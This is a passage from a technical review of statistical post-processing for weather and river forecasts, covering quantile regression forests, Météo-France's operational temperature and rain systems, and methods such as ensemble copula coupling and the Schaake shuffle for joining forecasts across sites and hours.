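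Thirteen of the descriptors cover the catchment, including its area, altitude, aridity, share of snow and response time to rain. Six others give the mean and standard deviation of the simulated flows, the observed flows and the errors. The experiment removed both groups together, along with the region, so we can't tell whether physical similarity or the statistics of past flows and errors helped more. This matters for rivers without a gauge, where four of the six statistics are unavailable.

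### Putting sites on a common scale

Pooling works only if the same value of a predictor means roughly the same thing at every site. A flow of 5 millimetres a day may be ordinary for winter in a wet mountain catchment but a flood in a dry lowland one. A pooled forest given raw flows would treat the two as similar.

El Ouahabi and colleagues therefore standardised the time-varying predictors and the errors within each catchment. They first subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, but a few extreme values distorted the result. They then used the median and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values. If $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of observed over simulated flow, the forest learns to predict

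$$z=\frac{\varepsilon-m_i}{s_i},$$

where $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the median and interquartile range of the errors in catchment $i$. Ignoring the small offset for days of zero flow, the corresponding flow quantile is

$$q_\tau(Q)=Q_{\text{sim}}\,\exp\bigl(m_i+s_i\,q_\tau(z)\bigr).$$

This step may partly explain why the French and German results disagree. The German forests predicted the temperature or gust itself, whereas the French forests predicted errors on a scale that is comparable across catchments. No study has tested this explanation directly.

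Standardisation failed in four catchments, all with frequent zero flows, where the national forest did much worse than the local one. For one of them, the Solenzara, a Mediterranean river, the national forest put the 95% quantile far too high. With an offset of 0.01, a river that is dry when the model simulates 0.5 millimetres a day has an error of $\log(0.01/0.51)=-3.9$. If a river flows at 4.5 when the model simulates 5, the error is only $-0.1$. A river that often runs dry therefore has many very large errors, mixed with errors of exactly zero on days when the observed and simulated flows are both zero. Few other catchments show this pattern.

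Taking the exponential then magnifies any error. Suppose the true 0.95 quantile of $z$ is 1.5 and the pooled forest returns 2. With $m_i=0$ and $s_i=0.2$, the forecast flow quantile is 1.49 times the simulated flow instead of 1.35. With $s_i=2$, it is 55 times instead of 20.

Differences between the two forests followed the same pattern. In the 1% of catchments with the most variable errors, the national forest's skill was lower than the local forest's by 0.30 on average, but by only 0.08 at the median. The national forest's skill was about 0.01 higher in the next 9% of catchments and about 0.02 higher in the remaining 90%. El Ouahabi and colleagues suggest using a transformation that handles zeros better, treating these rivers separately, or adding the number of zero-flow days as a descriptor, but they did not test these remedies. A simple safeguard is to compare the pooled and local forests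 on validation years and keep the local one wherever it is clearly better.

### Where the uncorrected river model did better

El Ouahabi and colleagues also scored the mean of each forecast distribution as a single-valued forecast. On the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, the national forest beat the uncorrected GR6J model in 75% of catchments, with a median of 0.87 against 0.86. On the Kling–Gupta efficiency, or KGE, GR6J beat every forest. The KGE combines three comparisons between forecast and observed flows,

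$$\text{KGE}=1-\sqrt{(r-1)^2+(v-1)^2+(b-1)^2},$$

where $r$ is their correlation, $v$ the ratio of their standard deviations and $b$ the ratio of their means. A perfect forecast scores 1.

They attribute the result to tuning the forests for probabilistic scores. Two other causes seem likely. GR6J's parameters were chosen to maximise a version of the KGE, and the mean of a predictive distribution varies less than the flow because it averages over what cannot be predicted. With a correlation of 0.93 and no bias, the forecast with the smallest squared error has $v=0.93$, which gives a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.865 and a KGE of 0.90. Stretching that forecast to the full variability of the flow lowers the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency to 0.86 and raises the KGE to 0.93. The mean can therefore have a lower KGE even when the forecast distribution is better.

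GR6J was fitted on 1977–2021, which overlaps the test years, and the climate descriptors raise a similar but smaller concern. El Ouahabi and colleagues told the journal's referees that they had not computed these descriptors separately for the training and test years. Only the pooled forests used the descriptors, so any benefit went to them, but long-term averages of rain and temperature probably contain little information about individual test days.

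### Sites without observations

A site with no record cannot have its own model, so a pooled model is the only option. The French national forest could not work there in its present form, because the standardisation needs past errors, several descriptors need observed flows, and GR6J needs observations to fit its parameters. El Ouahabi and colleagues expect the approach to extend to catchments outside the training set, but did not test this.

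Magni, Sutanudjaja and colleagues (2023), in *Global streamflow modelling using process-informed machine learning*, tested a pooled forest's flow predictions at sites it had not trained on. They used monthly flows from 2,286 gauging stations worldwide, each with a catchment of at least 10,000 square kilometres, and randomly split the stations into training and test sets five times. The base model, PCR-GLOBWB, simulates the global water cycle on cells about 50 kilometres wide, and they ran it without fitting its parameters to observations.

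The median KGE at the test stations rose from −0.03 to 0.51. Always forecasting the mean flow scores about −0.41, so the uncorrected model was only somewhat better than that at a typical station. Catchment descriptors and the base model's output were both important:

| Predictors | Median KGE at unseen stations |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected base model | −0.03 |
| Weather and catchment descriptors | 0.34 |
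| Weather and the base model's flows and water stores | 0.37 |
| All of these | 0.51 |

The correction worsened the results at about 20% of stations, where the median KGE fell from 0.50 to 0.23. The uncorrected model was already fairly good at these stations. At a site without a gauge, nobody can check whether the correction helps or hurts. Magni and colleagues found no single factor that explained the stations with poor scores, though they suspect dry climates and heavily engineered rivers.

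The choice of target also matters. In early trials the forest predicted the difference between observed and simulated flow, as in much post-processing. At unseen stations this corrected poorly and sometimes produced negative flows. For example, adding an error of −0.8 learned on other rivers to a simulated flow of 0.5 gives −0.3. Predicting the flow itself, as a depth of water over the catchment, avoided the problem. The forest's mean is then a weighted average of observed flows, which are never negative.

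The test used single monthly values as forecasts, so it doesn't show whether pooled quantiles stay calibrated at new sites. The base model was also poor to begin with, which left much more room for improvement than a fitted model would have. The random split probably placed many test stations on the same rivers as training stations, which makes them easier to predict than an isolated ungauged river.

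For weather, the German temperature results roughly indicate how well a pooled model could do at a new station. Pooled EMOS, which needs no local record, improved on the raw ensemble by 13%. The network that used altitude and position but no embedding improved on the raw ensemble by 22% with one year of data and 26% with nine. But all the test stations were also in the training data, and a network can use latitude and longitude to identify individual stations, so its gain at a new station would probably be smaller. A proper test would withhold whole stations as well as years, as El Ouahabi and colleagues recommend for catchments.

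## What does it take to run this every day for thousands of sites?

Running quantile regression forests for a whole country is mainly a problem of storage and time. Each forest keeps its training outcomes, so thousands of forests can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and the forecasting service has to load and apply them within minutes of receiving the raw forecast. The service also has to cover places without observations, and it has too many fits to check each one by eye.

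Météo-France built two such systems for its operational forecasts, one for temperature and one for hourly rain. *From research to applications* (Taillardat and Mestre, 2020) describes their design, size and run times.

### From raw ensemble to finished map

The temperature system starts from a 35-member global ensemble with a grid of about 7.5 kilometres over western Europe. Twice a day, it takes the raw forecasts for every third hour up to 108 hours ahead and interpolates them to 2,056 stations. Each combination of station and lead time has its own forest, which returns quantiles of the ensemble mean's error. Ensemble copula coupling, which a later section explains, then distributes the corrected values among the members. The last step spreads each member's temperatures from the stations to a one-kilometre grid of more than four million points. Each run produces more than 1,800 maps, because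 users receive the members as well as the quantiles and means.

The rain system uses hourly radar maps of France, which are adjusted to rain gauges and have one-kilometre cells, so it does not need stations. The raw forecasts come from a 16-member ensemble on a 2.5-kilometre grid. Taillardat and Mestre fitted forests for 13,900 blocks of 10 by 10 kilometres instead of for every grid cell, which cut the number of forests by a factor of 25. The system pools the 16 members' forecasts for the 25 grid cells in each block into one ensemble of 400 values. Pooling also reduces the penalty when the weather model puts a shower a few kilometres from where it falls.

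The radar gives 100 observed values per block and hour. Taillardat and Mestre kept the minimum, the three quartiles and the maximum, and used each as a separate training case. This makes the training set five times larger but adds no new weather situations, since the five cases share the same hour and predictors. The wettest square kilometre also gets a fifth of the weight, although it is only one of the 100 values, so the distributions may be somewhat too wide for a single point.

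Correction lowered the average CRPS for hourly rain by a third, from 0.118 to 0.079. Taillardat and Mestre trained the forests on one year and tested them on the other, using 400 of the blocks at each lead time. The raw ensemble forecast rain far too often. When all 400 raw values exceeded 0.1 millimetres, no rain fell in about 35% of cases. Taillardat and Mestre compared the forests only with the raw ensemble, so we don't know how much of the gain a simpler correction would have achieved.

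| | Temperature | Hourly rain |
|---|---|---|
| Places corrected | 2,056 stations | 13,900 blocks |
| Longest lead time | 108 hours | 45 hours |
| Archive | 2 years | 2 years |
| Trees per forest | 200 | 1,000 |
| Forests to load per run | About 300 GB | More than 600 GB |
| Computing the quantiles | 64 cores, 10 minutes | 162 cores, 22 minutes |
| Distributing them among members | 12 cores, 2 minutes | 432 cores, 3 minutes |
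| Spreading them over the map | 76 cores, 15 minutes | Not needed |

Both systems take about 25 minutes on Météo-France's supercomputer. *Example of operational post-processing using machine learning* (Taillardat and Mestre, 2020), a conference presentation from the same month, gives 15 minutes as the operational limit for the temperature procedure. The full chain exceeds this limit, unless the limit applies only to the spreading step. Each run uses about 30 core-hours for temperature and 80 for rain, and needs roughly a hundredth of the machines that run the weather model. Training took weeks on ordinary computers and a few hours on the supercomputer.

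Memory limits the speed more than processing power does. The rain system spreads its 162 cores over 18 machines, nine per machine, because each process has to hold its forests in memory. The next step doesn't use the forests and runs on 72 cores per machine.

### Why forests are so large

Once a linear correction has been fitted, a service needs only a few coefficients to make forecasts, not the archive. A quantile regression forest builds its forecasts from past outcomes, so the service has to keep them. For each tree, it also stores the splits (each with a predictor, a threshold and two branches) and the leaf that each archive case falls into.

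One station has about 730 daily cases in two years. If each leaf holds ten cases, a tree has about 73 leaves and 72 splits, and storing it takes roughly 290 numbers for the splits and 730 for the cases. A forest of 200 trees holds about 200,000 numbers. One forest for each combination of 2,056 stations and 36 lead times makes about 74,000 forests, or 15 billion numbers. At eight bytes each, they fill 120 gigabytes, which is the same order of magnitude as the 300 gigabytes that Météo-France loads. Four EMOS coefficients per station and lead time would fit in about 2.4 megabytes.

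The forests' size grows in proportion to the length of the training archive. In the German temperature test, forests needed several years of data to beat EMOS, but training the French temperature system on ten years instead of two would increase its size from 300 gigabytes to about 1.5 terabytes.

Pooling sites reduces the number of forests but not the storage. The 564 local forests that El Ouahabi and colleagues trained for French rivers hold the same three million days of data in total as their single national forest, so they need about the same space if each forest has the same number of trees and the same leaf size.

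Taillardat and Mestre saved space by removing the parts of each stored forest that forecasting doesn't need. Keeping only one random outcome per leaf, as described earlier, would cut the example's 730 case entries per tree to 73 and shrink the whole forest by nearly two thirds.

A separate temperature forest for each grid point was not feasible. Taillardat and Mestre estimate that these forests would take up around 4 terabytes in total. Scaling the station forests to all four million points of the one-kilometre grid would give about 600 terabytes, so their estimate presumably assumes a coarser grid or much smaller forests.

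### Spreading station corrections over a map

Météo-France therefore corrects temperature only at stations and estimates the values in between. For each member and lead time, the system fits a linear regression across the stations of a region, with the corrected temperature as the outcome, and then applies it to every grid point $s$:

$$T(s)=b_0+b_1R(s)+b_2\,a(s)+b_3\max\bigl(0,\,a(s)-a^*\bigr)+b_4\,d(s)+\sum_{k=1}^{4}c_kP_k(s)+r(s).$$

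Here $R$ is the raw temperature, brought from the 7.5-kilometre grid to the one-kilometre grid by simple regressions for each season and hour of the day. The altitude is $a$, the distance to the sea is $d$, and the four $P_k$ describe the shape of the surrounding terrain, such as whether the point lies on a peak or in a hollow. Each day, an automatic selection rule drops the terms that don't help. The last term, $r$, is the residual, the part of the corrected temperature at the stations that the regression does not explain.

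The two altitude terms let the temperature rise with height up to $a^*$ and fall above it, as it does on clear winter nights when cold air collects in valleys. With $b_2=0.004$ and $b_3=-0.010$ degrees per metre and $a^*=600$ metres, the terms add 2.4 degrees at 600 metres and nothing at 1,000 metres.

Interpolating the residuals carries local effects to nearby points. Suppose the forest gives 3.0 degrees at a station where the regression gives 4.5, a residual of −1.5. If the regression gives 4.0 at a grid point two kilometres away and the interpolated residual there is −1.2, the map shows 2.8 degrees.

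Taillardat and Mestre interpolate the residuals with a sum of smooth surfaces, each finer than the one before. The map differed from the station values by about 0.3 degrees with 12 surfaces and about 0.0001 degrees with 13. Adding a 14th surface made the computation take far longer. Standard alternatives such as kriging, which weights nearby stations by how strongly their values are correlated, were too slow.

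Spreading the corrections from stations to the places between them raises the root mean square error by about 0.3 degrees. Météo-France measured this on single-valued temperature forecasts, which had used the procedure since May 2018. The test stations were a separate set that record only daily extremes and report too late for use in the correction. Removing ordinary stations and predicting them from the rest had suggested a larger increase. Taillardat and Mestre attribute the difference to forecast and interpolation errors partly cancelling. They did not test whether the probabilities remain calibrated between stations, where intervals should be wider to allow for the extra error.

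This approach suits variables that closely follow terrain and the raw forecast, such as temperature and humidity. It needs a dense station network. In Spain and Italy, where the network was thin, the regression could use only the raw temperature.

### Fitting, checking and falling back automatically

For rain, Taillardat and Mestre cut more than 50 candidate predictors to 25 to limit the size of the models. The discarded predictors mostly repeated information in the ones they kept. The smallest and largest rainfall amounts in the ensemble mattered most on average, followed by wind and humidity at medium levels of the atmosphere. A short list also helps in daily operation, because any predictor can fail to arrive.

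Taillardat and Mestre tried more than 920 combinations of settings and chose 1,000 trees, two candidate predictors per split and a minimum node size of ten. In their presentation, they describe the forest's settings as fairly easy to tune and stable across locations compared with those of other machine learning methods. This stability matters more to a weather service than a small gain in score, because tuning 13,900 blocks one by one would multiply the training time.

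The Royal Meteorological Institute of Belgium (RMI) has automated the whole fitting process for a much simpler correction. *Statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts at the Belgian met service* (Demaeyer, Vannitsem and Van Schaeybroeck) describes the system, which has run since the summer of 2020 for temperature and wind gusts at 11 stations. It shifts and stretches the ensemble members with a linear formula that uses one predictor. Twice a week, ECMWF reruns its newest model for the same calendar date in each of the past 20 years. RMI's system downloads these runs and refits its coefficients on a five-week window, which gives about 200 cases per station and lead time, all from a recent version of the base model. The reruns are available only every six hours, so the system interpolates the coefficients for the hours in between. Forests have no coefficients to interpolate, but a service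 could interpolate their quantiles instead.

Automatic fitting also needs automatic checks. In the American river benchmark, the neural network failed in 10 of 511 catchments, and the same rate among the 74,000 models of the French temperature system would mean about 1,450 bad ones. Forests are safer because their quantiles cannot leave the range of past outcomes. For other learners, the remedy proposed in the river benchmark is to compare the width of each interval with that of a simple method, such as linear quantile regression, and use the simple forecast if the two differ greatly. If EMOS gives a 90% interval of 6 degrees and a network gives 60, the network has almost certainly failed. This check works at any scale and runs before the forecast goes out. Comparing the pinball loss of both methods over the past month at each site would catch slower failures, such as those caused by a replaced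 thermometer.

Neither check shows whether a map looks physically plausible. In their presentation, Taillardat and Mestre warn that the usual scores miss large, unphysical mistakes and that developers must look at the maps. They inspected the maps for a storm on 22 October 2019 that brought more than 300 millimetres of rain to parts of southern France, and found no unrealistic quantiles. With more than 1,800 temperature maps per run, people can inspect only a sample.

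An ordinary tree cannot send a case past a split on a predictor that has not arrived. The French temperature forests take some predictors, including sunlight and other radiation, from a separate single forecast. Most of these are available only out to 60 hours, and the radiation out to 78 hours, so forests for longer lead times do without them. Those forests' distributions were slightly too narrow at the longest lead times, which Taillardat and Mestre attribute to the missing predictors. Since that loss is tolerable, a forest trained only on the ensemble's own variables would be a reasonable fallback when the single forecast is late. It would take up more storage, though, and EMOS is a lighter alternative because it needs only the ensemble mean and variance.

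Météo-France also protects itself by combining forecasts. Zamo (2025), in *Post-traitement statistique des prévisions de vent*, describes a weighted average of several raw and corrected forecasts that adjusts its weights as new observations come in. A common rule of this kind multiplies each weight $w_k$ by a factor that shrinks with the forecast's latest penalty $\ell_k$, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

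$$w_k\;\leftarrow\;\frac{w_k\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_k}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_j}} .$$

If two forecasts start with equal weights and have penalties of 1 and 3, their new weights are 73% and 27% when $\eta$ is 0.5. A correction that fails after a change in the base model therefore loses influence automatically. If a forecast is missing, the system can rescale the remaining weights. For rules of this family, there is a theoretical limit on how much worse the combination can do than a good single forecast, whatever the weather. Météo-France used the method for single-valued temperature forecasts in 2025, and Zamo notes that it also works for distributions.

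### What smaller models save

In *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024), Pic, Dombry and colleagues compared forests with a single neural network for predicting three-hour rainfall over southern France, 21 hours ahead. The network, a U-Net, treats the forecast as an image. It combines information from neighbouring grid points at several scales and returns the parameters of a rainfall distribution at every point. They trained both methods on three years of data and tested them on a fourth.

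The forests, one for each of 21,504 grid points, needed about 15.3 billion stored values for this one lead time, while the U-Net needed about a million. Pic and colleagues averaged ten trained networks, which brings the total to about ten million values, still about 1,500 times fewer than the forests need. The forests lowered the raw ensemble's CRPS by 23.5% and the better U-Net lowered it by 22.4%. The U-Net was slightly ahead, at 24.5% against 23.6%, when the sea and the edges of the map, where it did badly, were left out.

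The U-Net saved storage, but its forecasts were not calibrated in the wettest areas. In a forecast for 3 November 2022, one version gave a substantial probability of heavy rain to an area that stayed dry, because its spread parameter had become very large. Capping the parameters fixed this in one of the two versions but made the forecasts worse near the edges of the map, so Pic and colleagues left the cap out. A service that used the U-Net would have less to store but would need to monitor its forecasts, for example by comparing them with a simple benchmark.

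One network can also serve many lead times. In *Self-attentive Transformer for Fast and Accurate Postprocessing of Temperature and Wind Speed*, Van Poecke, Finn and colleagues (2024) corrected 20 lead times up to five days ahead with one model. It improved the CRPS of the raw ensemble by 16.5% for temperature and by 9% to 10% for wind. It also scored better and ran up to six times faster than the member-by-member correction, which needs separate coefficients for each grid point and lead time. The reference values came from a reanalysis on a 25-kilometre grid, so the gains may differ at stations.

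A forest can also be small if it is trained on little data, as in the British road-temperature system described earlier, but it then can't use a long archive or most weather predictors.

### What weather and flood services run now

Météo-France has extended its correction well beyond the two systems of 2020. Zamo's 2025 overview covers corrections to ensemble forecasts of temperature, wind and gusts, rain and humidity, all in operation or due to start that year. The temperature and humidity corrections still use stations and interpolation. For wind from its main global model, the service fits an ordinary random forest for each grid point and lead time. An ordinary forest stores only leaf means, so this design takes less storage than it would with quantile forests. Of 93 AI projects that Roquet (2025) counted at Météo-France, 49 were in post-processing. *Post-traitement statistique de la prévision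 d'ensemble de surcotes* (Kpogo-Nuwoklo, Paradis and colleagues, 2023) describes a related effort to correct the service's operational storm-surge ensemble.

The UK Met Office uses an open-source system called IMPROVER, described by Moseley, Ayliffe and colleagues (2025) in *Recent updates to the Met Office IMPROVER post-processing system*. IMPROVER first turns the forecasts of several British and European models into probabilities on a 2-kilometre grid for Britain and a 10-kilometre grid for the world. It then applies physical and statistical corrections, blends the results into one forecast reaching 14 days ahead, and finally extracts values for individual sites.

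In September 2026 the Met Office's site temperatures still relied on EMOS. *Finding more skill in UK temperature forecasts* (Ayliffe, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service fits one set of coefficients to all sites together and adjusts for the height difference between each site and its grid cell, because every method must also work at sites that return no observations. At German stations, pooled EMOS had a CRPS about 12% worse than local EMOS, which roughly indicates how much skill this requirement sacrifices at sites that do have observations. The Met Office has been testing quantile regression forests and other methods under the same constraint. It has also worked on replacing EMOS with a variant that corrects departures from each place's normal climate, so that shared coefficients suit different places better.

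IMPROVER's first use of machine learning was a quantile regression forest for visibility, which is hard to describe with a standard distribution. *Improvements to the Met Office operational Visibility diagnostic using Machine Learning* (Grant and Evans, 2026) describes the forest, which went into operation in early 2026. On a public benchmark, it improved the ranked probability skill score, a counterpart of the CRPS for a set of thresholds, by 45% over the raw forecast and beat a distributional regression network. On the Met Office's own data, the improvement was 9% for thresholds below 7.5 kilometres and 22% over all thresholds. The gains may be smaller there because the Met Office had already improved the physical visibility calculation that feeds the forest, leaving less to correct.

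Australia's Bureau of Meteorology has also adopted IMPROVER, replacing a platform that handled only single-valued forecasts. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) tests the Bureau's existing system on forecasts from an AI weather model.

*From Radar Observations to Renewable Energy* (Reyniers, Bonnefoy and colleagues, 2026) lists the operational systems that Belgium's RMI uses for forecasts from minutes to days ahead. They include a 24-member rain forecast that combines radar with weather models, hourly road forecasts for about 155 stations, and probabilistic power forecasts for offshore wind farms that supply about a tenth of Belgium's electricity. The road system uses a physical model of the road's heat balance rather than a statistical learner.

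Flood services have moved more cautiously towards forests. France's flood-warning network, Vigicrues, mostly runs its river models as single forecasts and adds the uncertainty with operational post-processing tools. As a possible next step, Tiberi (2024) studied quantile regression forests for ensembles made by varying the river models' most influential parameters. *Prévisions des crues et des inondations* (2026), from the French research institute INRAE, describes the institute's work with Vigicrues from the early 2000s on real-time flood forecasting and its uncertainty. The European Flood Awareness System, which forecasts rivers across the continent up to 15 days ahead, also post-processes its forecasts at gauges. Matthews evaluated that method in a thesis that also covers rivers without gauges, where services usually leave forecasts uncorrected.

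## How are separate forecasts joined across places and hours?

Correcting each site and hour separately gives good probabilities for one place at one time, but not the chance that two places will be wet together or the distribution of a day's total rain. Suppose two neighbouring catchments each have a 30% chance of heavy rain tomorrow. The chance that both get it is 30% if storms always hit the two together, 9% if their rain is independent, and zero if a storm can hit only one of them. All three cases are consistent with the separate forecasts, but the flood risk on a river that drains both catchments differs greatly between them.

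### Why hourly quantiles do not add up

The quantiles of hourly rainfall generally cannot be added to get the same quantile of the day's total. Suppose each hour of a day has a 20% chance of 1 millimetre of rain and is otherwise dry. The 0.9 quantile for each hour is 1 millimetre, so the 24 quantiles add up to 24 millimetres. If the hours are independent, the 0.9 quantile of the day's total is 7 millimetres. The sum is correct if all 24 hours are always wet or dry together.

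Adding hourly quantiles can also underestimate the quantile of the daily total. If each hour has a 5% chance of 1 millimetre of rain and is otherwise dry, every hourly 0.9 quantile is zero, and so is their sum. But if the hours are independent, the day has a 71% chance of some rain, and the 0.9 quantile of its total is 3 millimetres.

A joint forecast avoids the problem by supplying complete scenarios, in which each ensemble member has a value for every site and hour. Users can then add up the 24 hours within each member and take the 0.9 quantile of the totals. Writing a formula for the joint distribution is rarely practical because it can cover so many quantities. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, give the example of five weather variables on a 500 by 500 grid, at ten heights and 72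 lead times, which makes 900 million quantities.

### Ensemble copula coupling

Ensemble copula coupling, or ECC, borrows the missing pattern from the raw ensemble. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how the variables depend on each other, whatever their individual distributions. ECC has three steps:

1. Correct each site and hour separately, with EMOS, a forest or any other learner.
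2. Take as many values from each corrected distribution as the raw ensemble has members, usually the quantiles at evenly spaced levels.
3. Hand these values to the members in the order of their raw forecasts. The member with the lowest raw value gets the lowest corrected value, and so on.

In the table, three members forecast rain at two sites. The corrected values are 14, 17 and 20 mm at site A and 7, 9 and 12 mm at site B.

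| Member | A: raw | A: rank | A: corrected | B: raw | B: rank | B: corrected | Total, A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 17 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 24 |
| 2 | 15 | 3 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 32 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 23 |

Member 2 was the wettest at both sites before the correction and still is. The corrected distribution at each site has not changed, because ECC only decides which member gets which value. For $M$ members, the value that member $m$ receives at site $l$ is

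$$\hat x^{\,l}_m = F_l^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{rank}(x^{\,l}_m)}{M+1}\right),$$

where $x^{\,l}_m$ is its raw forecast and $F_l$ the corrected distribution. If members tie, ECC ranks them at random. Drawing random values from $F_l$ instead of evenly spaced quantiles also works, but Flos, François and colleagues (2025), in *COBASE*, found that it gave worse scores at every station they tested, and that the harm carried over to the joint forecast.

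Météo-France chose ensemble copula coupling (ECC) for its temperature system because it needs almost no computation beyond sorting. In a forecast from 3 October 2019, two ensemble members placed a weather front in different positions, and each member still showed its own front after correction, reordering and interpolation to the map.

ECC assumes that the raw ensemble has the right pattern even though its values are wrong. This is plausible for a weather model, whose equations link neighbouring places and successive hours, but Schefzik and colleagues advise checking it against observations. The assumption fails for details smaller than the model's grid. If two stations take their raw forecast from the same grid cell, every member has the same rank at both, so ECC makes their corrected values always rise and fall together. The actual weather at the two stations may differ, for instance when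 a shower hits only one. ECC also cannot produce more scenarios than the raw ensemble has members. With 17 members, its highest value at each site is the 0.944 quantile.

### The Schaake shuffle

The Schaake shuffle uses the same reordering but takes the ranks from past observations. Clark, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2004), in *The Schaake shuffle*, introduced it for rain and temperature and reported that it recovered almost all of the observed correlation between sites, between variables and over time.

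Suppose site A recorded 9, 4 and 6 millimetres on three past days and site B recorded 1, 3 and 2. The ranks are 3, 1, 2 at A and 1, 3, 2 at B. Arranging the corrected values from the table above in these orders gives scenarios of 20 and 7, 14 and 12, and 17 and 9 millimetres. Their totals are 27, 26 and 26 millimetres, whereas ECC gave 24, 32 and 23. The two methods give the same forecast at each site, but the chance of a total above 30 millimetres is one in three with ECC and zero with the shuffle.

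Past observations contain real local detail, and a long record can supply many scenarios. The shuffle needs no ensemble, so it also works when the base model gives a single forecast, as most rainfall-runoff models do. Its main weakness is that it picks past days by date alone, typically from the same time of year, so it may apply a pattern from scattered showers to the forecast of a broad winter storm.

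Two refinements choose the days more carefully. The similarity-based shuffle takes days on which the raw ensemble had a similar mean and spread. The minimum-divergence shuffle looks for a set of days whose observations, taken together, resemble the corrected distributions. It minimises

$$\sum_{l}\int \bigl(F^{\text{past}}_l(x)-F_l(x)\bigr)^2\,dx,$$

where $F^{\text{past}}_l$ is the distribution of the chosen days' observations at site and hour $l$.

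Another option is to model the correlations between sites with a fitted distribution, usually a multivariate normal. In their COBASE method, Flos and colleagues fit the distribution to data from the previous 30 days, draw a sample from it, and use only the sample's ranks to reorder the corrected quantiles.

| Method | Source of the pattern | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Today's raw ensemble | An ensemble | Copies the ensemble's faults and its size |
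| Schaake shuffle | Past observations | A long record at all sites | Ignores today's weather |
| Similarity-based shuffle | Observations on days with similar forecasts | Long records of observations and raw forecasts | Similar days may not exist |
| COBASE | Correlations fitted to recent observations | About a month of data | Assumes a form for the dependence |

ECC is the natural choice for a large ensemble with a fine grid, especially when the weather model has just changed and has no archive of past forecasts. The shuffle suits small ensembles, coarse grids and single forecasts. Austria's weather service, for example, had too few past forecasts from its new ensemble to use the similarity-based shuffle, and its old ensemble had only 17 members for ECC to use.

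### When dry members must become wet

Rain causes a problem for both methods because many values are exactly zero. Suppose 12 of 16 members are dry at a place, but the corrected distribution gives only a 50% chance of no rain. Four of the dry members must then become wet. Their raw values are tied at zero, so the method picks the four at random. It picks separately at each grid point, so a member's map has many isolated wet spots, some of them where the same member forecasts clear skies.

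*Generating Calibrated Ensembles of Physically Realistic, High-Resolution Precipitation Forecast Fields* (Scheuerer and Hamill, 2018) shows the same fault in the Schaake shuffle. Scheuerer and Hamill forecast rain around the Russian River in California on a 2.5-kilometre grid, with ranks from 11 past dates. Where the past days were dry and the forecast was wet, the maps had noisy patches. In one area nearly all the past days were dry, so a trace of rain on the remaining one ranked highest and became as much as 70 millimetres in the forecast. Their remedies adjust the amounts on a whole past or forecast map until they match the corrected distributions, instead of reordering values point by point.

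Météo-France uses a modified ECC for hourly rain, which Taillardat and Mestre call bootstrapped-constrained ECC. Its system corrects blocks of 25 grid points and 16 members, so each block has 400 raw values and 400 corrected quantiles to assign. If the raw ensemble gives a higher chance of rain than the corrected forecast, ordinary ECC is enough, because the lowest raw amounts become dry. This is probably the usual case, since the raw ensemble forecasts rain too often. Otherwise, the system repeats ECC 250 times, ranking ties randomly each time, and averages the results. It then lets a dry value become wet only if the same member has raw rain within three grid points.

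Taillardat and Mestre illustrate this with two ensemble members at three grid points in a row, where the neighbour rule reaches only one point. The six corrected values are 0, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7.

| | Member 1: point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Member 2: point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rain | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After averaging | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| After the neighbour rule | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

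The two raw zeros share the corrected values 0 and 4, so each gets their average, 2. Point 2 of member 2 keeps its 2 because rain falls next to it, while point 1 goes back to zero. The pattern is realistic, but the amounts lose some accuracy. Averaging replaces 0 and 4 with two 2s, and the neighbour rule cuts the block's total from 27 to 25, so the members no longer reproduce the corrected distribution exactly.

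To check that the hours fit together, Taillardat and Mestre added up the corrected hourly forecasts into daily totals for October 2019. The CRPS of these totals was no worse than the raw ensemble's. The storm maps described earlier also showed quantiles of these totals. The evidence is modest, since it covers one month and shows only that the correction did not make the totals worse. The procedure also does not correct timing errors. Taillardat and Mestre expect that correcting daily rain directly would work better for users who need only the daily total.

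### Scoring a joint forecast

The CRPS cannot detect a wrong pattern, because it grades each site alone. The energy score extends it to several sites by replacing absolute differences with distances between whole vectors:

$$\text{ES}=\frac1M\sum_{m}\lVert \mathbf x_m-\mathbf y\rVert-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{k}\lVert \mathbf x_m-\mathbf x_k\rVert .$$

Here $\mathbf x_m$ lists member $m$'s values at all sites and $\mathbf y$ lists the observations. The variogram score compares the differences between pairs of sites:

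$$\text{VS}=\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\Bigl(|y_i-y_j|^p-\frac1M\sum_m|x_{m,i}-x_{m,j}|^p\Bigr)^2 ,$$

with weights $w_{ij}$ and an exponent $p$ of 0.5 or 1. Lower is better for both.

Suppose that at each of two sites, one ensemble member forecasts 0 millimetres of rain and the other forecasts 10, and 8 millimetres falls at both. The same member could forecast 10 at both sites, or each member could forecast 10 at only one.

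| Scenarios | CRPS at each site | Energy score | Variogram score ($p=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (10, 10) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| (0, 10) and (10, 0) | 2.5 | 4.7 | 100 |

The variogram score is far more sensitive to a wrong pattern, but it misses other faults. Adding 5 millimetres to every value would not change the score, because the differences between sites stay the same. Researchers therefore report both scores.

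### Recent tests of reordering

Correcting each site separately can make the pattern across sites worse than it was in the raw ensemble. Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, corrected two-day ECMWF forecasts for 129 German wind stations and 69 temperature stations with EMOS. The CRPS improved by 13% for wind and 12% for temperature, and the energy score by 4% and 3%, but the variogram score became significantly worse for both variables.

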